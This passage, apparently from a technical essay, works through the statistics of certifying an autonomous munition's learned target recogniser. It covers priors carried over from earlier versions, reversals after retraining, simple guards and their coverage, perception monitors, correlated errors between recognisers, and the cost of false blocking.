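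Zhao and colleagues avoid this by asking for a firm upper limit on R and two beliefs about the share of perfect products. With a limit of 6%, ten flawless products reduce the doubt from 5% to 3.5%, and fifty reduce it to 0.8%. But the limit is hard to defend, and the remaining doubt depends heavily on it. In their example, a company and its regulator negotiate after fifty flawless products. The company sets the limit at 0.91% and ends with a doubt of 0.05%. The regulator begins with a doubt of 10%, sets the limit at 9.8%, and ends with a doubt of 11%.

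They also expect that few companies will have fifty similar products. Their most convincing case is a product line that one team builds with the same methods and tools, under similar budgets and deadlines. A manufacturer that had written geofence checks for ten munitions might come close to that case. The target recogniser cannot benefit in this way, because even a good recogniser is likely to make some wrongful proposals. A recogniser that passes a trial would nearly always be one of the imperfect but reliable products counted in R.

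### Training runs that look alike

A developer of recognisers might still hope to use its process as evidence of a low pfd. It also seems able to overcome the shortage of products, since it can train a hundred networks in the time another team takes to write one guard. If Littlewood and Wright's rule applied, then after a hundred flawless networks the next would have a 99% chance of being flawless too.

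Networks developed by the same process can have the same test score and still behave differently in new conditions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in a 2020 paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Many different networks can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. In one experiment, they trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on some kinds of degraded image, such as pixelated ones.

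R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had found an even larger effect in language models. They trained a hundred copies of the same model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On a test of whether the copies detected that two nouns had changed places, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%. Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may vary less. An assessor would need to see how much scores vary across trained copies of the munition's own recogniser.

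Suppose the developer trains twenty recognisers, and none makes a wrongful proposal on 3,000 scenes in clear weather. The rule gives the next one about a 95% chance of doing the same. But if only fifteen of the twenty also pass 3,000 scenes in smoke, the next one's chance of passing in smoke is closer to 75%, and the developer can't tell from its results in clear weather whether it will. The developer can test every recogniser in smoke and discard those that fail, but can't do this for conditions that nobody has thought of, such as a new kind of camouflage.

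Repeated training runs also have much more in common than separate products do. All twenty recognisers learn from the same labelled images, so if those images include no buses with roof racks, all twenty may mistake such a bus for a troop carrier. The runs show how much the random starting values matter, but they count as only one product when used as evidence about the data. If there is a 10% chance that the images lack something important, a thousand successful runs cannot raise θ above 90%.

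A developer could avoid this problem by counting separate projects, each with its own data, but it will have few of them. Each would need a service record in which someone had checked whether the recogniser identified its targets correctly. The projects would also have to be similar, and developers often replace the network design, training data and camera between products. A new version of an existing recogniser is a closer comparison, but it needs its own argument. With two comparable projects and no known failures, the rule gives a chance of two in three.

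### Standards for machine learning

Standards bodies are trying to do for learned software what DO-178 did for ordinary code. In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, has worked on this since 2019. Its draft guidelines, which EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls a "process standard", went out for public comment in August 2025. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE had listed the end of that year.

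Other fields already have published guidance on developing safe AI. Developers who follow the University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, work through six stages, from defining the safety requirements of a learned component to deploying it, and build a written safety argument as they go. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for road vehicles, covers the safety of AI components throughout their life. The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on making military AI dependable, in 2024.

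An assessor may reasonably prefer a recogniser whose developers followed one of these documents, since the documents address real sources of failure such as poor data. But none of them can yet justify a value for θ. DO-178B had been in use for 22 years when Daniels complained that nobody had statistics on how well it worked, and the oldest of the machine-learning documents is only about five years old. Adding target failure rates to these documents would not justify a value either. IEC 61508 sets such targets for each safety integrity level, but an assessor still needs evidence that products certified to a level meet its target.

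Proposals for autonomous weapons are at an even earlier stage. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues examine how the Royal Navy could approve such weapons. The Navy now asks whether equipment is safe to operate and whether trained people operate it safely. Spayne and colleagues argue that neither question fits a weapon that makes its own decisions, and that the usual certification by software integrity level cannot assess its AI. They add a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", with checks ranging from individual computations and training data to the weapon's effects on people where it operates. They state no failure rate. They describe their conclusions as preliminary and considered widespread procurement of autonomous systems unviable when they wrote.

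*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that test results can satisfy every process requirement without justifying a conclusion about how the system will behave in the field. They exclude classical machine learning, so their findings do not apply directly to the munition's recogniser. But two of their remedies, making narrower claims and setting conditions under which old test evidence expires, would still suit it.

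Spayne and colleagues would give a new weapon interim accreditation, and full accreditation only after long and consistently safe use. This would eventually produce the record of outcomes that process standards lack, but the first users would bear the risk. Without a stated failure rate, nobody can say how much safe use is enough. If the Navy chose the munition's limit of one in a thousand and used the classical calculation, the interim period would last 2,995 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack. A munition with a true pfd of one in 200 would, on average, make its first wrongful attack after about 200 decisions. The Navy could then withdraw the accreditation, as the proposal allows, if someone recognised the attack as wrongful.

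## What an earlier model version says about its successor

The manufacturer of the example munition retrained its recogniser from an earlier version. If the earlier version had a good record, the manufacturer can argue that the new one is better, and that treating the two as equally good is therefore cautious. An assessor who accepts this derives a distribution for the old version's pfd from its record and uses that as the prior for the new version. The two programs do the same job and share much of their training data, so the argument looks safer than one based on a family of different products.

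### Certain improvement can still mislead

Suppose an assessor gives even odds that the old recogniser's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is one in 10,000 or one in 100, and is certain that the new one is no worse. If the assessor uses the same even odds as the prior for the new version, 300 failure-free demands raise confidence in the lower pfd to 95%. But retraining might have left a good recogniser unchanged and improved a bad one from one in 100 to one in 500, which is still not good enough. A recogniser with a pfd of one in 500 has a 55% chance of passing 300 demands without failure, compared with 5% for one in 100, so the assessor should then be only 64% confident that the pfd is one in 10,000.

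*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result for the expected pfd, the chance of failure on the next demand. Even if the new system is certain to be at least as reliable as the old one, using the old system's distribution can give too low a figure once the new system has passed some tests. In the worst case, a very reliable system's successor is no better, and an unreliable system's successor is still poor but likely to survive the trial.

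In one of their examples, the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) follows a beta distribution with an average of about one in 1,000. The middle column below shows the result of applying Bayes' rule directly to that distribution, and the last column shows their worst case.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Expected pfd, old distribution as prior | Expected pfd, worst case with certain improvement |
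|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,110 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 38,000 |

The error grows with testing. After 100,000 demands, the supposedly cautious prior understates the expected pfd by a factor of three.

### Doubt about both versions

An assessor will rarely be certain that a new version is an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues therefore use a probability, here called φ, that the new version's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old one's. They combine it with a bound on the old pfd, which the assessor believes has probability α of being wrong. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least φ − α.

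If we are 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001, and φ = 0.9, that probability is 0.89. Before testing, the worst prior assigns the remaining 11% probability to the new system failing every time, so its expected pfd could be as high as 0.11. The table shows how testing lowers this figure, with φ = 0.9 throughout.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | Bound on the old pfd only | Bound, and a 50% probability that the old system was perfect |
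|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the expected pfd never falls below 0.001, however long the trial runs. The worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs is that the old system only just met its bound and the new one is exactly as good. In the last column, the two beliefs imply at least a 40% probability that both systems are perfect, because 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4. Each success makes that possibility more likely, so the expected pfd keeps falling.

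The munition's assessor cannot solve the problem this way, because the old recogniser had known errors and so had no chance of being perfect. Retraining may have corrected all of them, but φ concerns only whether the new version is at least as good as the old, imperfect one.

The assessor could instead say more about how low the old pfd might be. If they can defend the whole beta distribution from the first table, then with φ = 0.9 the limit drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,700. The old pfd had a 10% chance of being below that value, and the worst prior places all of the 10% doubt about improvement on those cases. But this again requires the assessor to defend a complete prior.

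### Carrying a test record forward

The munition's claim is a bound on the pfd held with 95% confidence, and Zhao and colleagues have a theorem for that kind of claim. Suppose the old version has passed a demands without failure and the new one b demands. The assessor has confidence θ that the old version's pfd is at most ε, and sets no lower limit on it. If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence that the new version's pfd is at most p is G / (G + H + K), where

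G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

H = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

K = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ.

G stands for the case in which both versions have a pfd of ε, H for the case in which both just miss the claim, and K for the case in which the old version was perfect and the new one just misses the claim. A perfect old version would have passed any number of demands, so the old version's record affects G and H but not K, which only tests of the new version can reduce.

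Zhao and colleagues apply this to the self-driving car that needed 69 million fatality-free miles at θ = 0.9. Once the old version has driven them, a new version needs no further miles if φ = 1, because the two records then count as one. It needs about 19 million if φ = 0.99 and about 170 million if φ = 0.8. The last figure is more than twice the old version's 69 million because the old version started with 90% confidence of its own, while any initial confidence in the new version comes from the old one through φ.

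Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the munition had a pfd of at most one in 10,000 with the old recogniser, and suppose the old version then passed the 830 demands this prior requires.

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Failure-free demands on the new version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 242 |
| 0.95 | 912 |
| 0.9 | 1,455 |
| 0.8 | 2,190 |
| 0.5 | 3,703 |

Even at φ = 0.95, the new version needs a longer trial than the old one did. Littlewood and colleagues suggest φ = 0.5 as a conservative value after an ordinary bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. At φ = 0.5, the munition needs more demands than the 2,995 in the classical trial.

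### When a longer old record hurts

With φ = 0.95, a longer clean record for the munition's old version at first reduces the number of demands the new version needs, then increases it. The new version needs 1,344 demands if the old one has no test record, 562 if the old one passed 3,000, 1,235 if it passed 10,000, and 3,456 if it passed 30,000.

A function with a probability of failure on demand of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 demands without failure, so a record of 30,000 passes suggests that the old version was much better than that. Under the worst prior, the old version can be that good only if the new one just misses the claim. Stronger evidence for the old version therefore makes it more probable that the new one just misses the claim.

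Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, expect readers to object to such a prior because experience gives no reason to think that an excellent system will have an inadequate successor. They reply that the prior is consistent with everything the assessor has stated. If the assessor has left out something they know, they should add it to the partial prior. But the prior may also be an extreme version of a reasonable one, in which case the assessor cannot dismiss it just because the result is unwelcome.

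### Stronger claims of improvement

Salako and colleagues generalise the claim of improvement in two ways. The assessor can state a probability that the old version met a certain level and the new one is no worse, or can apply φ separately within several ranges of the old pfd. Both can shorten the new trial, but neither removes the reversal. In their examples with θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, confidence peaks when the old record is about six or seven times as long as a single system would need, then declines as the record grows.

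They also find that, in the basic model, raising φ slightly doesn't change the result if the assessor has the same confidence θ in each version separately and φ is lower than θ.

The reversal disappears under a condition that Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call unconditional improvement. The new version must be no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true pfd was. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence then approaches

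φ(1 − ε)ᵇ / [φ(1 − ε)ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ].

This is the formula for a single system with φ in place of θ. An assessor with θ = 0.7 would normally need 2,329 failure-free demands for the munition. With unconditional improvement at φ = 0.9 and a very long old record, 830 would be enough. Without any tests of the new version, confidence cannot exceed φ. The theorem covers only the limit of a very long old record, so it doesn't establish how long that record must be.

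Evidence for unconditional improvement has to show that the new system is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. Suppose past projects show that products built with a newer method were no worse than older ones in 95% of comparisons. This supports an ordinary φ of 0.95, but not unconditional improvement, because the old product may have been exceptionally good. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system. Unless the designers made a mistake in adding the monitor, the new system fails only on demands where the old one also failed, however rare those were. This argument doesn't apply to a retrained network, which can fail on demands that the old one handled correctly.

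The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer. They suppose that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and take φ = 0.9 on that basis. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. This is only a rough guide, because some of the confidence levels behind it are too high. For example, they give a confidence of 84.4% for 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, but a prior that satisfies all their stated beliefs gives 82.7%. They leave changes to the system itself, such as retraining, to future work.

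### Fielding in stages

A force could also start with a few munitions and expand their use as the clean record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how long each stage can last. For a 95% chance of no accident, a system with a 92% prior probability of perfection can next operate for five times as long as it already has. With a prior of 82%, it can operate for as long as it already has, and with a prior of 50%, for a fifth as long.

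If the munition met the first condition, 1,200 engagement decisions without a wrongful attack would support 6,000 more. Those decisions would take five years at 1,200 a year, but only six months if a war raised the rate tenfold. If a fleet grows steadily from the start, the fivefold allowance lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been in service.

The munition cannot be given a 92% probability of perfection because of its recogniser. Bishop and colleagues also allow for quasi-perfection, a pfd too low to matter over the planned use. If we have 92% confidence that the pfd is at most one in 10,000, then after 20 decisions without a wrongful attack, there is a 94% chance of none in the next 100. After 200 such decisions, the chance of none in the next 1,000 is only 86%, because even a function that meets the bound could easily fail once in 1,000 decisions. Staged fielding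 therefore works for the recogniser mainly at the beginning.

It also requires that neither the system nor its use changes, or at least that no change reduces safety. Bishop and colleagues warn that this may not hold for learned systems, because repairs might make the pfd go up and down with no clear downward trend. A force that retrains its recogniser between stages must therefore justify φ each time.

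### What retraining breaks

A programmer who corrects one line of a conditional check can often show which inputs the change affects, but retraining a neural network can change any of its weights, and so its output on any image. A reversal, which researchers call a negative flip, occurs when the old model was right about a case and the new one is wrong.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a new model misclassified ImageNet photographs that an old one had classified correctly. The old model was a small network trained on half of the 1,000 classes, and the new one a larger network trained on all of them. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. But 6.14% of the test images in these classes were ones that the old model had got right and the new model got wrong, so the new model must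 have corrected the old one's errors on about 9.4%. With the best training method they tried, 3.49% were still newly wrong.

They trained every model from scratch, which tends to produce the most reversals, and adding classes produces even more. But reversals are also common in milder updates. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate when developers retrain on the old data plus some new data. *MUSCLE* (2024) found reversals in updates of language models, at rates above 60% in some cases, and found more of them when the overall gain was small. A mature recogniser probably improves in small steps, so its updates may also be prone to reversals.

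A change in the average score reflects only the difference between the number of cases an update corrects and the number it breaks, so it cannot show how many cases the earlier version got right and its successor gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example in which two updates change the score by the same amount, although one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

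These rates count every kind of error, including those that would be harmless in a munition. A high overall score can also hide an increase in dangerous errors. Suppose that in every thousand decisions the old recogniser misses 50 permitted targets and proposes 0.5 wrongful attacks on average, while the new one misses 25 and proposes 1.5. Total errors fall by almost half, but wrongful attacks triple and the munition no longer meets its limit.

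### What comparison could justify a high φ

For wrongful engagement, the relation between the two versions is

new pfd = old pfd − f + r,

where f is the share of demands on which retraining removed a wrongful proposal and r is the share on which it introduced one. φ is the probability that r is no larger than f.

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests compiling a set of critical cases, which could serve as a fixed test that every new version must pass. But developers are likely to fill the set with scenes that the old recogniser got wrong, and the new one can only do as well or better on those. Such a set measures f but misses reversals, which happen among the scenes that the old version got right. For a good recogniser, that is nearly all scenes.

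Measuring r takes a very large number of representative scenes. Suppose the old pfd was one in 10,000 and retraining removed half of the failures, so f is one in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that r is no larger than f, developers must test the new version on about 60,000 representative scenes and find no reversals. The better the old version was, the more scenes this takes, since f cannot exceed the old pfd. Developers with that many scenes could use them to test the new version directly. If it made no wrongful proposals, the result would support a pfd of one in 20,000, far stricter than the pfd claimed for the munition, without any evidence about the old version.

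Concentrating on difficult scenes reduces the number of scenes needed. If all reversals occur in the hardest 5% of demands, r stays below one in 20,000 as long as the rate within that group is below one in 1,000. Showing this takes 2,995 hard scenes, the same number as the classical trial. The developers also need evidence that no reversals occur in the other 95%.

A developer might prefer to estimate φ by counting earlier updates. If 19 of the last 20 had left the pfd no worse, φ might be around 0.9. Salako and colleagues expect assessors to estimate φ this way for ordinary repairs. For a recogniser, however, the developer would have to compare very low failure rates for each of the 20 updates.

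Developers can also try to prevent reversals. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that limit the reversal rate during training, methods that keep the old model and combine its answers with the new model's, and a veto that can only withhold an answer. A limit enforced on training images may not hold in a war. Keeping the old model is more promising for a weapon, if the munition carries both recognisers and proposes an attack only when they agree.

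Any wrongful proposal by the pair is then one the old recogniser would also have made alone, so the pair cannot have a higher pfd than the old recogniser under the same operational profile. This holds however good the old version was, as unconditional improvement requires. An assessor might defend φ = 0.99, leaving 1% for mistakes in connecting the two versions. With that φ, if the old version had passed its 830 demands, even the ordinary two-version formula would require only 242 more.

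Requiring both versions to agree before an attack increases the number of missed targets. If the old recogniser misses 10% of permitted targets and the new one misses 5%, the pair misses between 10% and 15%. The pair also cannot attack a type of vehicle that the old version never learned to recognise, even though recognising that type may be why the force wanted a new version.

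## Confining the strong claim to a simple guard

Requiring two recognisers to agree limits the harm that retraining can do, but the decision still rests on learned components that nobody can call perfect. Littlewood and Rushby instead propose pairing a complex component that does the main work with a much simpler one that can stop it. For the complex component, the assessor claims only modest reliability, which testing can support. The assessor claims a probability of perfection only for the simple one. In the example munition, the simple component is the guard. Besides checking the search area, it could enforce the time limit, block attacks close to listed sites such as hospitals, and abort an attack when the radio link to the crew fails.

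Engineers in other fields already build systems this way. Some pacemakers have a hardware-only core that backs up their more complex software. Aviation guidelines suggest that a function needing the strictest assurance, Level A, can combine a main channel developed to Level C with a monitor developed to Level A. Littlewood and Rushby worked out what failure rate an assessor can claim for such a pair.

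### Why these two figures multiply

Let a be the chance that the recogniser makes a wrongful proposal on a random demand, and b the probability that the guard is imperfect. Assume for now that the guard's task is to block every wrongful proposal. A wrongful engagement then needs both a wrongful proposal and an imperfect guard, because a perfect guard would have blocked it. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect guard, namely that it misses every wrongful proposal. This gives

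pfd ≤ P(wrongful proposal and imperfect guard) = a × b.

The last step works because imperfection is a property of the whole guard and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, that error is no evidence of whether the guard's code contains a fault. If a and b are both one in 100, the pfd is at most one in 10,000.

Two failure rates cannot be multiplied like this, because some demands are hard for both components. Suppose smoke affects 1% of decisions, and two recognisers each fail on 10% of the smoky ones and never otherwise. Each has a pfd of one in 1,000, and the product is one in a million. But even if their failures within the smoke are independent, both fail on one decision in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the product suggests. In general,

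P(both fail) = product of the two pfds + Cov(d₁, d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ measure how difficult each demand is for each component. The covariance is positive when they find the same demands hard, and an assessor will rarely know its size. Rushby notes that three versions with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would reach one in a billion if their failures were independent, and that engineers have largely abandoned this idea.

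The product a × b is an average over all the guards the development process might have produced, but a force deploys only one of them. If every munition carries the same guard, the average of one wrongful engagement per 10,000 decisions combines a 99% chance of none with a 1% chance of about a hundred.

A single problem, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as a permitted target, could also defeat both components at once. Littlewood and Rushby give this a probability C and assume that the system then always fails, so the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × a × b. In their example, C is one in 100,000, a is one in 1,000 and b is one in 100. The bound is then about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

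### Claims multiply and doubts add

An assessor will not know a and b exactly. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) shows how to combine separate beliefs about each. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that a is at most one in 100, and 95% confident of the same bound for b, can be at least 90% confident that the pfd is at most one in 10,000. The two bounds multiply to one in 10,000, and the two doubts of 5% add up to 10%.

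The combined claim can be false only if at least one of the two beliefs is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the doubts about each. This holds even if the beliefs depend on each other, for example because a bad test result would make the assessor suspect that the developers had misunderstood both components. The munition's claim needs 95% confidence, so the assessor can divide 5% of doubt between the two beliefs, perhaps 4% for the recogniser and 1% for the guard.

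The same beliefs support a much weaker statement about the average chance of failure on the next demand, which could be as high as 5%. That is the worst case, in which the 5% doubts about the two components coincide and, if those doubts are right, the recogniser is always wrong and the guard is certain to be imperfect. Few assessors would believe this. If they are also certain that a is no higher than one in 20 and b no higher than one in five, the figure drops to about one in 1,700. Firm upper limits on a and b are therefore very useful, and a short trial can provide much of the evidence needed to justify the limit for the recogniser.

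### What the guard can detect

No simple guard can block every wrongful proposal, although we have so far required it to. For example, it would allow an attack on a bus inside the search area unless one of the other three checks happened to block it. Even if its code is perfect, the guard can block only the failures it can detect.

Let k, the coverage, be the share of the recogniser's wrongful proposals that a perfect guard would block. The bound becomes

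pfd ≤ a × [(1 − k) + k × b].

If a and b are both one in 100 and coverage is 60%, the bound is 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.006), or about 0.0041. That is 41 times the simple product of 0.0001 and four times the munition's limit. The table shows the bound in wrongful engagements per thousand decisions, with a fixed at one in 100.

| Coverage | Guard 10% likely to be imperfect | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.6 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
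| 80% | 2.8 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

At 60% coverage, making the guard a hundred times less likely to be imperfect lowers the bound by less than 2%. Raising coverage from 60% to 95% lowers the bound by 85%. A mathematical proof that the guard's code is correct can justify a low probability that the guard is imperfect, but it has no effect on coverage.

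A guard with moderate coverage still saves some testing. If coverage is 60% and the guard is perfect, the munition meets its limit as long as the recogniser makes at most one wrongful proposal in 400 decisions. With 1% doubt about the guard, the assessor needs 96% confidence that the recogniser meets that rate. This takes 1,286 failure-free demands by the classical calculation, compared with 2,995 without a guard.

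But somebody has to establish the 60%. Suppose the manufacturer claims 90% coverage. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need a sample of at least 29 wrongful proposals, all of which the guard could have blocked. If the recogniser makes one wrongful proposal in a hundred decisions, collecting 29 takes about 2,900 decisions. Showing high coverage therefore requires about as much testing as the trial that the guard was supposed to replace. Testers could collect wrongful proposals faster by choosing difficult scenes, but the share that falls outside the search area might then differ from the share in real use.

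Coverage is also easy to inflate. Suppose that over a given period the recogniser makes four wrongful proposals inside the search area and six outside it, so the geofence covers 60% of them. If the munition is then fitted with a wider camera and makes 36 wrongful proposals outside the area, but still four inside, coverage rises to 90% although people inside the area are in as much danger as before. An assessor should ask separately for the rate of wrongful proposals inside the area.

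Shared equipment limits the benefit further. In an analysis of monitors for continuously running systems, Littlewood and Rushby put failures of shared mechanisms, such as a common sensor, in a separate term outside the product. The munition's geofence and its attack coordinates both depend on the navigation unit. If navigation errors alone caused a wrongful engagement in one of every 2,000 decisions, they would use up half of the munition's allowance, however good the guard's code was.

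### Guards that need perception

A guard needs its own learned perception component to detect a bus inside the search area. Developers have mainly tried two kinds of monitor. Out-of-distribution detectors flag images unlike the training data, on the assumption that the recogniser is less reliable on them. Other monitors check the recogniser's outputs or internal signals for signs of error.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for comparing such monitors. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful function from false alarms. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.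 The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard that counted a badly placed outline as an error. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against fixed limits, another checked image properties such as brightness, and a third examined the network's internal signals.

Together the three monitors caught 48% of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images. They rejected about 41% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. They add that engineers can verify and certify monitors with fixed rules, which fits the case for a simple guard. In this experiment, however, the fixed-limit monitor alone caught less than a quarter of the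 errors.

False alarms are especially common when a monitor is set to catch a high share of errors. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that warns when a laser-based detector has missed a road user. The table shows how many good frames it wrongly flagged at different settings.

| Share of faulty frames flagged | Share of good frames flagged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
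| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | over 90% |

These figures do not transfer directly, because the monitor detects missed objects and a weapon's guard would have to detect false targets. But a guard with similar performance would have to block about two-thirds of the munition's legitimate attacks to reach the 91% coverage that the claim requires when a and b are one in 100. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not claim that it is enough to assure safety.

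An experiment from the US Navy and the Air Force's munitions directorate comes closest to the munition's task. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle and tested them on real radar images. For the four networks they examined closely, an out-of-distribution detector flagged 23% to 56% of the misclassified images and 14% to 29% of the correctly classified ones. The networks often classified unfamiliar images correctly. For example, one network's detector flagged 92% of a set of clean simulated images, although the network classified 91% of that set correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot replace a measure of whether the network is right.

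Better results are possible in some settings. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor for a driving system's perception network detected 29 of 31 failures that the system had not noticed, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The paper attributes one of the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but for an assessor it lowers coverage either way. Thirty-one failures are also too small a sample for the munition. They justify 95% confidence only that coverage is above 81%. With a recogniser that errs once in 100 decisions, 81% coverage allows about 1.9 wrongful engagements per thousand.

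### A second recogniser

The guard could instead be another recogniser, trained separately, that must also classify the object as a permitted target. The argument would then again depend on multiplying two failure rates, and recent measurements suggest that the covariance is large. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

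If two recognisers each made a wrongful proposal on one decision in 100, with a correlation of 0.53, both would do so on

0.01² + 0.53 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0053

of decisions, or about one in 190. The second recogniser would roughly halve the rate of wrongful engagements, where independence would divide it by a hundred. To meet the munition's limit, the correlation would have to be below about 0.09. The correlation might be different for rarer errors, so the calculation only illustrates the size of the problem.

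Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models are more alike. A second recogniser that used a different sensor, such as radar or a thermal camera, would probably share fewer errors with the first. An assessor would still have to measure what share of the first recogniser's wrongful proposals the second accepts. Multiplying that share by the first one's error rate gives the rate at which wrongful proposals pass both, however correlated their errors are.

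### What false blocking costs

When the guard blocks a legitimate attack, no wrongful engagement occurs, so the munition's pfd is unaffected. But the user loses the target or, in the worst case, soldiers who were relying on the attack die. Littlewood and Rushby include this in the total risk, as the rate of false alarms multiplied by the loss from each.

False alarms also affect the pfd indirectly, because users may switch off a guard that often gets in their way. Suppose a guard has 95% coverage and a 1% probability of imperfection, and the munition with this guard makes 0.6 wrongful engagements per thousand decisions, which is within its limit. If crews disable the guard for one decision in ten, the rate rises to about 1.5 per thousand.

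Designers can do similar damage while trying to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. A munition would have the same weakness if its recogniser could override the guard whenever its confidence was high enough.

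A guard can also cause harm by following its rule correctly. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor classified such readings as a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish the perfection of a monitor from how well its rule matches the event it is meant to detect. Because that match varies from one situation to another, it needs a measured failure rate and cannot have a probability of perfection.

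### Why the ground is easier to specify than a target

Military aviation already uses a guard that overrides the main decision-maker. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid a crash, perhaps after losing consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

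Its task suits a guard well. Engineers can define a collision in terms of position, speed and terrain height, all of which the aircraft can measure or look up. The system doesn't have to determine why the aircraft is descending, and the terrain is fixed and undisguised. Because the laws of motion determine how much room a recovery needs, the system can also wait until the last moment to act, which keeps false alarms rare.

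*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction. If engineers have a clear statement of what is safe, a monitor can raise an alarm when the system violates it. If they have only sample data, the monitor has to predict from the samples whether the current input is safe. A geofence falls in the first group, along with collision avoidance, because being outside a polygon is as measurable as being too low. But the munition can only infer from examples whether a vehicle is a troop carrier or a bus full of civilians.

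### A human approver

A person who checks each proposal could recognise a bus without a written specification. (The munition still counts as autonomous only if that person can veto attacks but need not approve them.) People also make different mistakes from machines. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how much humans and models agreed in which distorted images they got right. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

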